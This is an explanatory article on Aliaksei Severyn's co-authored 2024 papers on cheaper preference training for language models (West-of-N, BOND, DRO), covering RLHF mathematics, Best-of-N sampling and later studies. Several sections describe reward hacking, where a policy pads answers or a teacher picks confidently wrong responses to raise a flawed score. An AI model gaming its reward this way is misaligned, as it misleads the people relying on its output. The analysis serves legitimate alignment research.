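# Aliaksei Severyn's co-authored research on cheaper preference training for language models

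## Severyn's career and the basics of preference training

Aliaksei Severyn is a researcher at Google who works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini. In 2024 Severyn co-authored three papers on preference training, the stage at which a model that already writes fluent text learns to write the kind of answer people prefer. That stage is expensive, and each paper tries to lower a different cost. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to generate artificial comparisons between answers, so that a developer can buy fewer real ones. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train a model to answer in one attempt about as well as it would by writing many answers and keeping the best. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Direct Reward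 Optimisation (DRO), which learns from ratings of single answers, such as a user's thumbs-up.

Severyn is last of five authors on West-of-N, 11th of 18 on DRO and 17th of 20 on BOND. In machine learning, the last author is often the person who supervised the project, so West-of-N is probably the paper Severyn shaped most. It is hard to judge someone's contribution from a place in the middle of a long list, but the DRO paper marks four people as equal contributors, and Severyn is not one of them.

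### From Trento to Gemini

Severyn earned a doctorate from the University of Trento in Italy in 2015 with a thesis titled *Modelling input texts: from Tree Kernels to Deep Learning*. Tree kernels compare two sentences by counting the fragments their grammatical parse trees share. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists papers by Severyn on kernels starting in 2010 and on neural networks starting in 2015.

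Severyn's years at Google are harder to document. The Org's *Aliaksei Severyn*, an undated, unsourced page on an org-chart site, lists Severyn as a Research Director and Principal Scientist who has been at Google since June 2015. It also credits Severyn with leading post-training (the stage after a model's first, general training) for the free-tier Gemini model. Google Research's *Aliaksei Severyn*, a company profile page, lists publications but no job title. The best evidence for a senior role is the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models. Its contributor list names Severyn as a co-lead of core modelling for the Gemini app, responsible for "Conversationality". This is consistent with the org-chart page but does not confirm the present title or the free-tier job. Severyn does not appear to have made any public statement on AI alignment or safety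 outside co-authored papers.

### Cheap labels before 2024

Well before the three papers, Severyn was working on ways to train models without many human labels. In *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision* (2017), Mostafa Dehghani, Severyn and three colleagues trained neural networks to rank documents for a search query. Such training normally requires people to judge which documents are relevant. The team instead ran 5 million queries from AOL's search logs through BM25, an old formula that scores a document mainly by how often the query's words occur in it, and trained the networks on its output. This approach is called weak supervision, in which an automatic process supplies labels that are cheap but contain many errors.

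The networks outperformed BM25, the formula used to train them. The abstract on Google Research's page reports gains of more than 13% on a collection of news articles and more than 35% on a large web collection, in mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality. It attributes the gains to feeding the networks raw data and letting them learn their own representations of it.

A student model trained on noisy labels can learn its teacher's errors. To address this, *Avoiding Your Teacher's Mistakes* (2017), a follow-up by Dehghani, Severyn and two others, trained two networks together. The first learned the task from the weak labels. The second used a small set of trustworthy labels to learn to estimate how reliable each weak label was, and its estimates scaled the updates to the first network. On document ranking and sentiment classification, the method beat the baselines and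 learned faster.

A second line of work used large models as teachers. For *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2023), Lucie Charlotte Magister, Severyn and three colleagues fine-tuned small models on step-by-step solutions written by much larger ones. The small models improved on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning tasks. Similarly, in a 2021 paper on grammar correction, Severyn and four colleagues used a large multilingual model to clean up the labels in Lang-8, a popular but noisy dataset. Severyn and three of those colleagues later wrote *West-of-N* with Alizée Pace, who was an intern at Google.

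Severyn's 2024 papers resemble his earlier work to varying degrees. The resemblance is close for West-of-N, in which a model labels training data for its own successor, and reasonable for BOND, in which a model learns to imitate a procedure that takes more computation. It is weaker for DRO, which is designed to learn from human ratings, whereas the 2017 ranking work was designed to need no human signal, not even clicks. This connection is an interpretation of the publication record, and Severyn has not announced a research programme linking the papers.

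### From comparisons to a reward model

According to Sessa and colleagues, developers generally train a large language model in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to follow instructions from examples of good responses. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to give responses that people prefer. Google still used a similar process in 2025. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning stages. It also reports that the model itself now helps to control data quality and that training makes more use of rewards that a program can verify.

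Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy and write it as π(y|x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually the SFT model.

RLHF starts from preference pairs. A rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the dataset stores the prompt x, the winner y₊ and the loser y₋. One dataset that Pace and colleagues use, from the AI company Anthropic, has about 170,000 preference pairs.

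A pile of comparisons cannot score a new response, though. For that, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number r(x, y). The link between the comparisons and the number is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y₊ beats y₋ | x) = exp(r(x, y₊)) / [exp(r(x, y₊)) + exp(r(x, y₋))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x, y₊)) turns the right-hand side into σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability therefore depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

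Adding 10 to every score changes none of the formula's predictions, so comparisons can show that one response is better than another but not that either is good. The formula also gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

To train the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of

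log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

over all the pairs. Take the negative of this as a penalty. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 3 costs about 0.05, while a pair it ranks the wrong way round by 2 costs about 2.1. Most of the pressure therefore comes from the pairs it gets wrong.

Human judgement is the expensive part of preference training. Pace and colleagues cite an earlier finding that doubling the training data raises reward-model accuracy by only about 1%. Richemond and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because two strong responses are hard to tell apart. They also point out that comparisons generally come from paid raters, whereas ordinary users could supply thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at a much larger scale.

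### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to score well on it without straying too far from where it started. The standard objective is to choose the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that were unlikely under the old one. The number β, written τ in the DRO paper, sets the strength of the penalty. According to Sessa and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned in pre-training and to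 limit reward hacking, which the last part of this section discusses.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective for any one prompt as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π = π* maximizes the objective.

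The ideal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, B rises to 23%. With β = 0.25 it rises to 86%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward, so this training can only shift probability among responses the model could already produce.

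The formula for π* can't be used directly because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce, which nobody can compute. Standard RLHF instead approaches π* gradually. The policy repeatedly generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as REINFORCE or PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Responses generated by the model being trained are called on-policy. Generating them throughout training takes a lot of computation and is technically awkward, which is one of Richemond and colleagues' complaints about the standard method.

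### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a much simpler way to use a reward model to get better answers, and it doesn't change the language model's weights. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Sessa and colleagues call it surprisingly strong for such a simple method, and they cite earlier experiments in which it achieved high reward while staying close to the reference policy.

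Sampling more responses and keeping the best one raises the chance of getting a good response, but each extra sample helps less. Suppose a good response is one that the reward model scores in the top tenth of what the language model would write for that prompt. A single sample is good 10% of the time, the best of 4 is good 34% of the time, the best of 16 about 81%, and the best of 64 about 99.9%.

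Every request takes compute in proportion to N, for as long as the model is in service. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day with N = 64 would generate 64 million responses and discard 63 million of them. Ordinary RLHF uses a lot of compute in training, but the model then generates only one response per question.

### Reward hacking

The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want, and optimisation tends to exploit the errors in that estimate. If raters happened to prefer the longer answer in most of the pairs they saw, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will then learn to pad its answers. Raising the score without improving the responses is called reward hacking.

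Under the solution above, if the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.25. Raising β strengthens the penalty and dampens the error, but it dampens every true improvement in the same way, so it can't replace a better reward model.

Best-of-N is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it does not train the policy. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours responses that the reward model overrates, and more draws make such a response more likely to appear. Sessa and colleagues note that a larger N helps at first but eventually leads to over-optimisation, which makes N a kind of regularisation setting, much like β.

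If the training pairs came from other models, the reward model has to score policy responses unlike those it learned from, and its errors on them may be large. West-of-N produces extra on-policy pairs for training the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. BOND takes a finished reward model and changes how the policy is trained, so that the extra computation for Best-of-N happens in a single training run instead of at every request. DRO fits the policy to the solution of the KL-penalised objective, using stored records that each contain one prompt, one response and one rating. It needs no comparisons or separate reward model, and it generates no new responses during training.

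## Making synthetic preference pairs for reward models: West-of-N

West-of-N uses a model trained on existing comparisons to pick the best and worst of the current policy's many responses to each prompt. These two responses become a synthetic pair for training the reward model. The name blends "worst" and "best". Pace and colleagues presented the work at an ICLR 2024 workshop as *West-of-N: Synthetic Preference Generation for Improved Reward Modeling*, then revised the paper in October 2024 and renamed it *West-of-N: Synthetic Preferences for Self-Improving Reward Models*. The results below come from the revision.

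### How the method builds a pair

The developer needs some preference pairs, unlabeled prompts, and a policy to draw responses from, initially the SFT model. The developer uses the existing pairs to train a teacher, a pairwise model that takes a prompt and two responses together and outputs "A" or "B". Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, it can fit circular preferences, and earlier work found pairwise models more accurate than ordinary reward models trained on the same data. The teachers in the paper agreed with human raters on 72.5% of held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, 66.9% of comparisons for helpfulness, and 71.4% for harmlessness.

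For each unlabelled prompt, the policy generates N responses, and the teacher is used to find the best and the worst. With N = 64, comparing every response with every other would take 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons. Pace and colleagues use a knockout tournament instead. The first round splits the 64 responses into 32 pairs, which takes 32 comparisons. Further rounds among the 32 winners find the best response in 31 comparisons, and rounds among the 32 losers find the worst in another 31, for a total of 94. A small drawback is that if the teacher's preferences are circular, the winner can depend on how the responses are paired.

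The developer can then filter the new pairs. One filter keeps the pairs whose preferred response the teacher predicts with the highest confidence. Another adds the two responses' log-probabilities under the policy, log π(y₊|x) + log π(y₋|x), and drops the pairs with the lowest totals. The developer chooses the cut-off based on validation performance.

Finally, West-of-N trains the reward model on equal numbers of old and new pairs. This student model is pointwise, meaning it scores one response at a time, as standard reward models do.

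### Why the extremes are easier to label

In self-training, which dates back to the 1960s, a teacher model labels new data and a student model learns from those labels. Like weak supervision, this can pass on the teacher's mistakes. West-of-N with N = 2 is plain self-training, because the teacher labels whichever two responses are sampled, including pairs of nearly equal quality, which it often mislabels.

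A larger N widens the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve, and the teacher's score for each response is its quality plus an independent error with the same spread. Given two random responses, this teacher picks the better one 75% of the time, close to the real teacher's 72.5% on Reddit summaries. Given 64 responses, the one it scores highest is better than the one it scores lowest more than 99% of the time. On average, half of the score gap between those two is error, but the other half is a difference in quality large enough that random variation almost never reverses the order.

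The experiments show the same pattern. On Reddit summaries, the reward model got worse than the base model at N = 2 but quickly surpassed it as N rose. GPT-4, used as a checker, also agreed with the synthetic labels more often at larger N, and eventually more often than it agreed with human labels that raters had marked as high-confidence.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Pace and colleagues also give a formal guarantee, Theorem 4.1. It assumes that, for any prompt and any pair of responses, the teacher's estimate of the probability that one response is preferable to the other is within ε of the true probability. Then, as N grows without limit, the probability that a West-of-N pair has the correct label is at least 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 if ε = 0.1.

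The proof subtracts ε twice:

1. Take a pair with a certain winner, so that P\* = 1. The teacher's estimate for this pair is at least 1 − ε.
2. With unlimited samples, the teacher is at least as confident about the pair it selects as about any other. Its estimate for the selected pair is therefore also at least 1 − ε.
3. The true probability for the selected pair can be lower than the estimate by another ε, which leaves 1 − 2ε.

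Step 1 assumes that some pair has a winner that is certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, no finite gap in scores gives a probability of exactly 1, although a good answer paired with gibberish comes close. If the clearest available pair has a true probability of 0.95, the bound at ε = 0.1 falls only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.75.

The bound on the teacher's error is much harder to accept, because it has to hold for every pair. Test accuracy is an average over pairs that resemble the training data, so it can't rule out a few pairs on which the teacher is badly wrong. Those few matter because the method selects the responses with the most extreme scores. Suppose 2% of the policy's responses are bad but have some quirk, such as a confident tone, that makes the teacher rate them above all others. At least one such response appears for about 4% of prompts when N = 2 and about 73% when N = 64,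 and each time the method picks a bad answer as the best. This is reward hacking, with the teacher's score as the target. The theorem excludes it only by assuming that ε is small for every pair, and once ε reaches 0.25 the guarantee is no better than chance.

Pace and colleagues recognise this danger and say a downturn at large N would be unsurprising. They saw none up to N = 64, the largest value they tried. That is reassuring for their datasets and teachers, but a downturn could appear at a smaller N with a weaker teacher.

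### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments use T5-XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. The datasets are Reddit TL;DR, in which raters compare summaries of forum posts, and Anthropic HH, which has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another test uses Gemma 2B, a smaller Google model, on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled comparisons. In the main setup, half of the human pairs are the base data.

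The authors measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons. They also used it to pick the best of 64 responses, and asked a judge how often that pick beat a single response from the SFT model. An ablation on Reddit TL;DR, which changes one ingredient at a time, gives these results:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs (base) | 70.9% | 85.2% |
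| Base + plain self-training | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Base + best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Base + West-of-N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Replacing a random rejected response with the worst one added 3.0 points of accuracy and 3.4 points of win rate. Some of the benefit also comes from the teacher's format, since pairwise teachers produced larger gains than pointwise ones.

Across the experiments, accuracy rose by up to about 2.3 points. Earlier work attributes a gain of roughly 1 point to doubling the human data, but the comparison is loose because the two numbers come from different studies. A more direct test on Reddit TL;DR compared two policies, one trained against a reward model built from all the human pairs and the other against a reward model built from half of them plus West-of-N pairs. Over 1,000 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the second policy's summaries more often. The abstract describes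 the effect more cautiously, as "comparable to the addition of a similar quantity of human preference data".

The authors attribute synthetic pairs' ability to compete with human ones to the human pairs being off-policy, with responses from other sources. Even at N = 64, West-of-N responses are orders of magnitude more likely under the policy being trained than the human pairs' responses are. Results from the two filters are consistent with this explanation. Filtering by likelihood improved accuracy on human comparisons less than filtering by teacher confidence did, but it led to better Best-of-N picks.

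### RLAIF, RLCD and repeated rounds

The paper compares West-of-N with two other sources of synthetic pairs. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a prompted language model chooses the better of two responses. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) needs no judge. It asks a model for, say, an "accurate" summary and then an "inaccurate" one, and assumes that the first is better. Adding human pairs to the training data improved both baselines considerably, but West-of-N still gave larger gains. The authors suggest that the RLAIF labeller sometimes misjudges responses, for example on what counts as harmful, and that RLCD's artificial prompts produce off-policy text.

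West-of-N needs initial preference data, but this can come from RLAIF instead of human raters. Starting from RLAIF pairs, without any human comparisons, it performed about as well as a reward model that started from human feedback. The quality of the initial data limits the gains, which were smaller with Anthropic's helpfulness data and RLCD pairs, both of which have noisy labels.

The procedure can be repeated by training the policy, sampling from the new policy, and using the latest reward model to label the next batch. On Reddit TL;DR, repeated rounds reduced accuracy on human comparisons somewhat, while the Best-of-N picks kept improving. Pace and colleagues read this as further evidence for on-policy data, since the human test pairs are off-policy. The same pattern would also appear if the reward model were drifting away from human judgement in a way the judge did not detect.

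The evaluation can't settle this, because both judges, GPT-4 and the Autorater, were models. The Autorater was trained on human comparisons held out from the reward models' training data, and it agreed with raters on only 71.3% of summary comparisons and 64.5% of helpfulness comparisons. The authors were right not to use a reward model to evaluate itself, but a judge trained on similar human data may share some of its errors. A human evaluation of the final responses would have been much stronger evidence.

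### Later tests of best-and-worst pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, ask what a reward model learns from such pairs when every label is correct. They first simplify the problem by drawing the winner and the loser from separate batches of N. With unlimited data, a response's learned score is then, up to a constant,

log [P(best of N) / P(worst of N)]

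so it depends on how much likelier the response is to come top than bottom. This preserves the true ranking but stretches it. For a response better than a fraction F of the policy's output, and with no ties, the score works out at about (N − 1) · log(F / (1 − F)). The gap between a median response and one at the 90th percentile is 2.2 when N = 2 and 138 when N = 64. Real reward models won't reach such numbers, but wider gaps do make the ranking easier to learn from few examples.

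As N rises, almost every pair sets an excellent response against a terrible one, so the data contains fewer comparisons between two decent responses. On artificial data with 131,072 training pairs, in a variant that pairs the best response with an independent random one, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points of accuracy. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, a larger N helped when pairs were scarce and made little difference when they were plentiful. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 matched 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. Best-and-worst pairs beat best-and-random pairs on small datasets and roughly tied with them on large ones.

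West-of-N needs a large N to make its labels reliable, because its teacher is fallible and N = 2 did harm. It therefore can't simply use the small N that Pukdee and colleagues recommend when labels are cheap, even though a teacher's labels are very cheap. The large N reduces coverage, but the human-labeled half of the training mix probably makes up some of the loss, since it still contains close calls.

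Best-and-worst pairs work less well when they train the policy directly through DPO, which skips the reward model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Across four models, performance fluctuated or eventually fell. They then tried 21 ways of choosing the pair from 200 responses. The best loser was usually a response two standard deviations below the mean score, not the lowest-scoring one, and using it raised one Llama model's win rate by about 3 points. Best-and-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, a sign of overfitting. The researchers recommend taking the highest-scoring of all the responses as the winner and the lowest-scoring of a random five as the loser.

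Paying to judge every candidate is also wasteful. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 models and used a reward model with uncertainty estimates to guess which two were furthest apart in quality. They sent only those two to the judge, whereas finding the true best and worst would have required judging all 30. Their datasets matched or beat those from earlier selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. This result supports West-of-N's idea that a large gap in quality makes a useful pair, and the method removes much of the labelling cost.

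### Self-trained reward models since 2024

The main obstacle is still a weak teacher, the model that labels the new pairs. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) started with 1,000 human preference pairs and added synthetic ones until the dataset was eight times as large. They had each reward model pick from 16 responses, then scored the picks with a strong, separate reward model. On Anthropic's data, the score rose from 1.49 to 1.63 when the reward model labelled its own new pairs, and to 1.93 when a well-trained outside model labelled them. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 0.69 to 0.75 with self-labelling and to 1.23 with outside labels. These results fit the finding that gains are smaller when the teacher is less accurate, although the self-labelling baseline was not West-of-N itself.

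Newer methods put more checks on the labels. In *ConsistRM* (2026), a reward model judges each pair several times and combines the result with its label from the previous round, which makes one round's errors less likely to persist. *PerSPL* (2026) presents a method for learning individual users' preferences. The first round uses only labelled comparisons, and later rounds add labels that the model assigned with confidence. Each round starts from a freshly initialised reward model, whose confidence is calibrated only on the real labels.

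### How developers mix human and synthetic labels

Large reward-model datasets now combine labels from people and language models, with people checking a small part closely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a "gold" set that human annotators produced using search engines and other tools. Language models produced a much larger "silver" set, guided by similar gold examples in their prompts. The team then used reward models to filter millions of existing pairs, checking whether the models' predictions matched the labels. The final training set had 26 million pairs, and the best model trained on it led all other open reward models on seven benchmarks at the time.

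In an early round of that project, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples recovered 0.9 points. Human effort can also go into explanations. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with critiques derived from human ones.

The equal mix in West-of-N is probably too crude as a general rule. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 45,000 human comparisons, 110,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini, or both. Pooling the two sets did no better than using the human data alone. The pooled data did better once they learned a weight for each example, using a small trusted dataset to determine which examples helped.

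In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. They trained policies with DPO on equal budgets of each. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget up to $1,000, but most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of three models overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. Mixing the sources generally did worse than using the better one alone, even when 99% of the money went to human labels, which gives roughly equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs. West-of-N uses the same proportion with better results, but its synthetic responses come from the policy in training and its pairs train a reward model, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

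## Training a model to match Best-of-N sampling: BOND

BOND, short for Best-of-N Distillation, moves the extra computation that Best-of-N sampling needs at every request into training. Sessa and colleagues worked out how likely Best-of-N sampling is to return each possible response, then trained a policy to match those probabilities. If the training succeeds, one sample from the new policy is as good, on average, as the best of N from the old one.

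### The Best-of-N distribution

Take one prompt, and let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response y outscores. Best-of-N sampling returns y when one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces y, and the others all lose with probability p^(N−1). Ignoring ties, this gives

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · N · p^(N−1)

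With N = 4, a response that beats only 10% of the reference policy's output becomes 0.004 times as likely as before. A median response (p = 0.5) becomes half as likely, and one that beats 90% becomes 2.9 times as likely. A response at about the 63rd percentile stays equally likely. No response's probability can rise by more than a factor of N.

The full theorem also covers repeated responses, which matter when answers are short. If a model gives a worse answer 90% of the time and a better one the other 10%, Best-of-4 returns the worse answer only when all four samples are the worse one, which happens 66% of the time. The better answer's probability therefore rises from 10% to 34%, slightly less than fourfold. Longer texts rarely repeat, and Sessa and colleagues found that correcting for repeats made little difference in practice.

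### The link to standard RLHF

The KL-penalised objective has the solution π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting r = log p and β = 1/(N − 1) gives

exp((N − 1) · log p) = p^(N−1)

and the rescaling supplies the missing factor of N. Best-of-N sampling is therefore the exact solution to an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the response's percentile rank. The choice of N sets the strength of the penalty: β is 1 when N = 2 and about 0.016 when N = 64.

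These values of β apply to ranks, not to the reward model's raw scores. For raw scores, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses strong assumptions to derive an equivalent β of roughly σ/√(2 log N) for large N, where σ measures the spread of the scores. This β shrinks only slowly as N grows.

Because the reward depends only on rank, doubling every score or stretching the gaps between scores doesn't change it. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad responses more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to the reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.7.

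Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two features make the method more robust to reward hacking, but don't test this directly. The idea has some merit, because an inflated score can multiply a response's odds without limit under the standard objective, whereas here the multiplier stops at N. But errors that change the ranking can still affect training. If the reward model ranks a confident wrong answer above every correct one, that answer gets nearly the full N-fold boost, and a larger N makes this boost larger.

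### Forward and backward KL

The KL divergence between the policy π and π_BoN depends on which distribution comes first, so there are two ways to measure the mismatch.

Forward KL, or KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over the responses that Best-of-N would return. It is large if the policy rarely produces a response that Best-of-N returns often, so minimising it pushes the policy to cover the whole range of good responses. Each training step draws N responses, keeps the best, and fine-tunes the policy on it. The risk is that the policy spreads its probability over too many responses.

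Backward KL, or KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own responses. It is large if the policy generates responses that Best-of-N would almost never return. A policy can keep it fairly low by generating only a few safe responses, so minimizing it can reduce variety. Apart from a constant factor, its gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with log p as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as β.

BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

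(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

The backward half requires an estimate of p for each response the policy writes. The simplest method is to draw several reference responses to the same prompt and count how many score no higher. Sessa and colleagues also trained a model to predict p, and this worked about as well in a test with N = 8.

### Replacing a large N with repeated small steps

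A large N makes both halves harder. The forward half needs N samples to produce one training example. The backward half depends on an estimate of p raised to the power N − 1, which magnifies small errors in p. At N = 64, estimating p as 0.95 when it is really 0.9 overstates the response's target probability about 30-fold.

Iterative BOND avoids this by repeating Best-of-2 over several rounds. The better of two responses, each already the best of two, is the best of four, so M rounds equal Best-of-2^M. Ten rounds give Best-of-1,024, though no round compares more than two responses at a time.

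In each round, the policy learns to match the Best-of-2 distribution of an anchor policy, which is initially the reference policy. The trained policy then becomes the anchor for the next round. The equality is exact only if training is perfect in every round. Every round also uses the same reward model, so repetition can't correct that model's mistakes. Sessa and colleagues link their approach to iterated amplification, an alignment proposal in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a slower, more capable process built from copies of itself. In BOND, the slower process only samples more responses to find one that the reward model scores highly.

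### J-BOND, the practical version

Sessa and colleagues recommend the J-BOND version for large models. At each step, it draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor for every prompt. The forward half fine-tunes the policy on the better of the two anchor responses.

Two anchor responses are too few to estimate log p well, so the backward half uses a cruder reward. The policy's response gets −log 16, or about −2.8, if it scores lower than both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. Since it loses to both with probability (1 − p)², the expected reward is −log 16 · (1 − p)². For a median response this is

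−log 16 · 0.25 = −log 2 = log 0.5

which equals log p exactly. The match is also close at p = 0.1, where the crude reward averages −2.2 and log p is −2.3. For very bad responses it is much too lenient: at p = 0.01 the figures are −2.7 and −4.6. The authors tried giving a separate reward to responses that beat one anchor response and lost to the other, but saw no gain.

The anchor gradually follows the policy. After each step, its weights become (1 − η) times their old values plus η times the policy's weights. With η = 0.02, the anchor moves at about the same pace as if it were replaced with the policy every 50 steps. J-BOND can include an extra penalty of strength γ on the policy's KL divergence from the anchor.

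The full update follows from the objective. Let y be the policy's response, y′ the better anchor response, r the crude reward, and d = log π(y) − log π_anchor(y). Write ∇log π(y) for the change in the model's weights that makes y more likely. With N = 2, both N − 1 and β equal 1, so gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

(1 − w) · ∇log π(y′) + [w · (r − d) − γ · d] · ∇log π(y)

J-BOND can subtract an average return from r − d to reduce noise. If the policy gives y a higher probability than the anchor does, d is positive and both penalty terms should make y less likely. But the pseudo-code in both versions of the paper gives the γ term the opposite sign, which would push the policy away from the anchor. This looks like a slip in the write-up, because a larger γ slowed the policy's drift in the experiments.

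### Results on summaries and Gemma models

The first experiments used XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a fine-tuned T5 model, and the reward model scored whether the article supported the summary. Sessa and colleagues tried N = 4, 8 and 16 with w = 0, 0.5 and 1, and estimated p from 16 reference responses per prompt. The equal mix (w = 0.5) lowered both divergences, which training on either one alone did not do. It also raised the summaries' reward ranks about as much as backward KL alone, and much more than forward KL alone.

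Iterative BOND, using steps of Best-of-2 or Best-of-4, kept raising the reward after the fixed-N runs had levelled off, so it removes the need to choose N in advance. At a given distance from the reference policy, however, the iterative and fixed-N runs reached about the same reward.

The larger experiments trained Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, as a chat assistant. Tests on the 2B model varied the anchor speed and the extra penalty. On the 7B model, updating the anchor gradually gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with much less drift. The main comparison, also on the 7B model, tested J-BOND against REINFORCE at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than any of the four REINFORCE runs, whose results varied greatly with β.

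The reward in those plots comes from the same reward model that J-BOND trains against. The plots show that J-BOND is efficient at raising that score, but they can't show whether people would prefer its answers. In the abstract of the July 2024 version, Sessa and colleagues claimed better results on several benchmarks, but that version contains no table comparing J-BOND with another training algorithm on them. The version published at ICLR 2025 adds one:

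| Benchmark | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The gain is large on GSM8K but small on MATH and Big-Bench Hard. On GPQA, the REINFORCE model scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The table reports the best of several checkpoints for each method, without error bars.

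The added comparisons of whole answers are weaker evidence. Gemini scored each model's answers against those of three Mistral models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. J-BOND's average scores were higher than REINFORCE's by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. The paper calls J-BOND's overall advantage significant, but differences this small are hard to interpret without error bars, and human judges would have provided even stronger evidence.

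### What BOND saves and what it still costs

A J-BOND run of 5,000 steps, with the paper's batch size of 128 prompts and three responses per prompt, would generate about 1.9 million responses. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day with Best-of-64 discards that many in about 45 minutes. Updating the weights takes additional computation, but for a busy service, replacing Best-of-N sampling with the trained model should soon save more computation than the training used.

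Ordinary RLHF is the more relevant comparison, though, because it also produces a model that answers in one try. J-BOND takes more compute per step than the REINFORCE baseline, since it generates three responses per prompt instead of two. Like RLHF, it needs a reward model. Its advantage has to come from a better trade-off between reward and drift, and from not having to try several values of β.

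Distillation is also less flexible, because a distilled policy needs more training when preferences change. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer using Best-of-N can respond to such changes by updating only the reward model.

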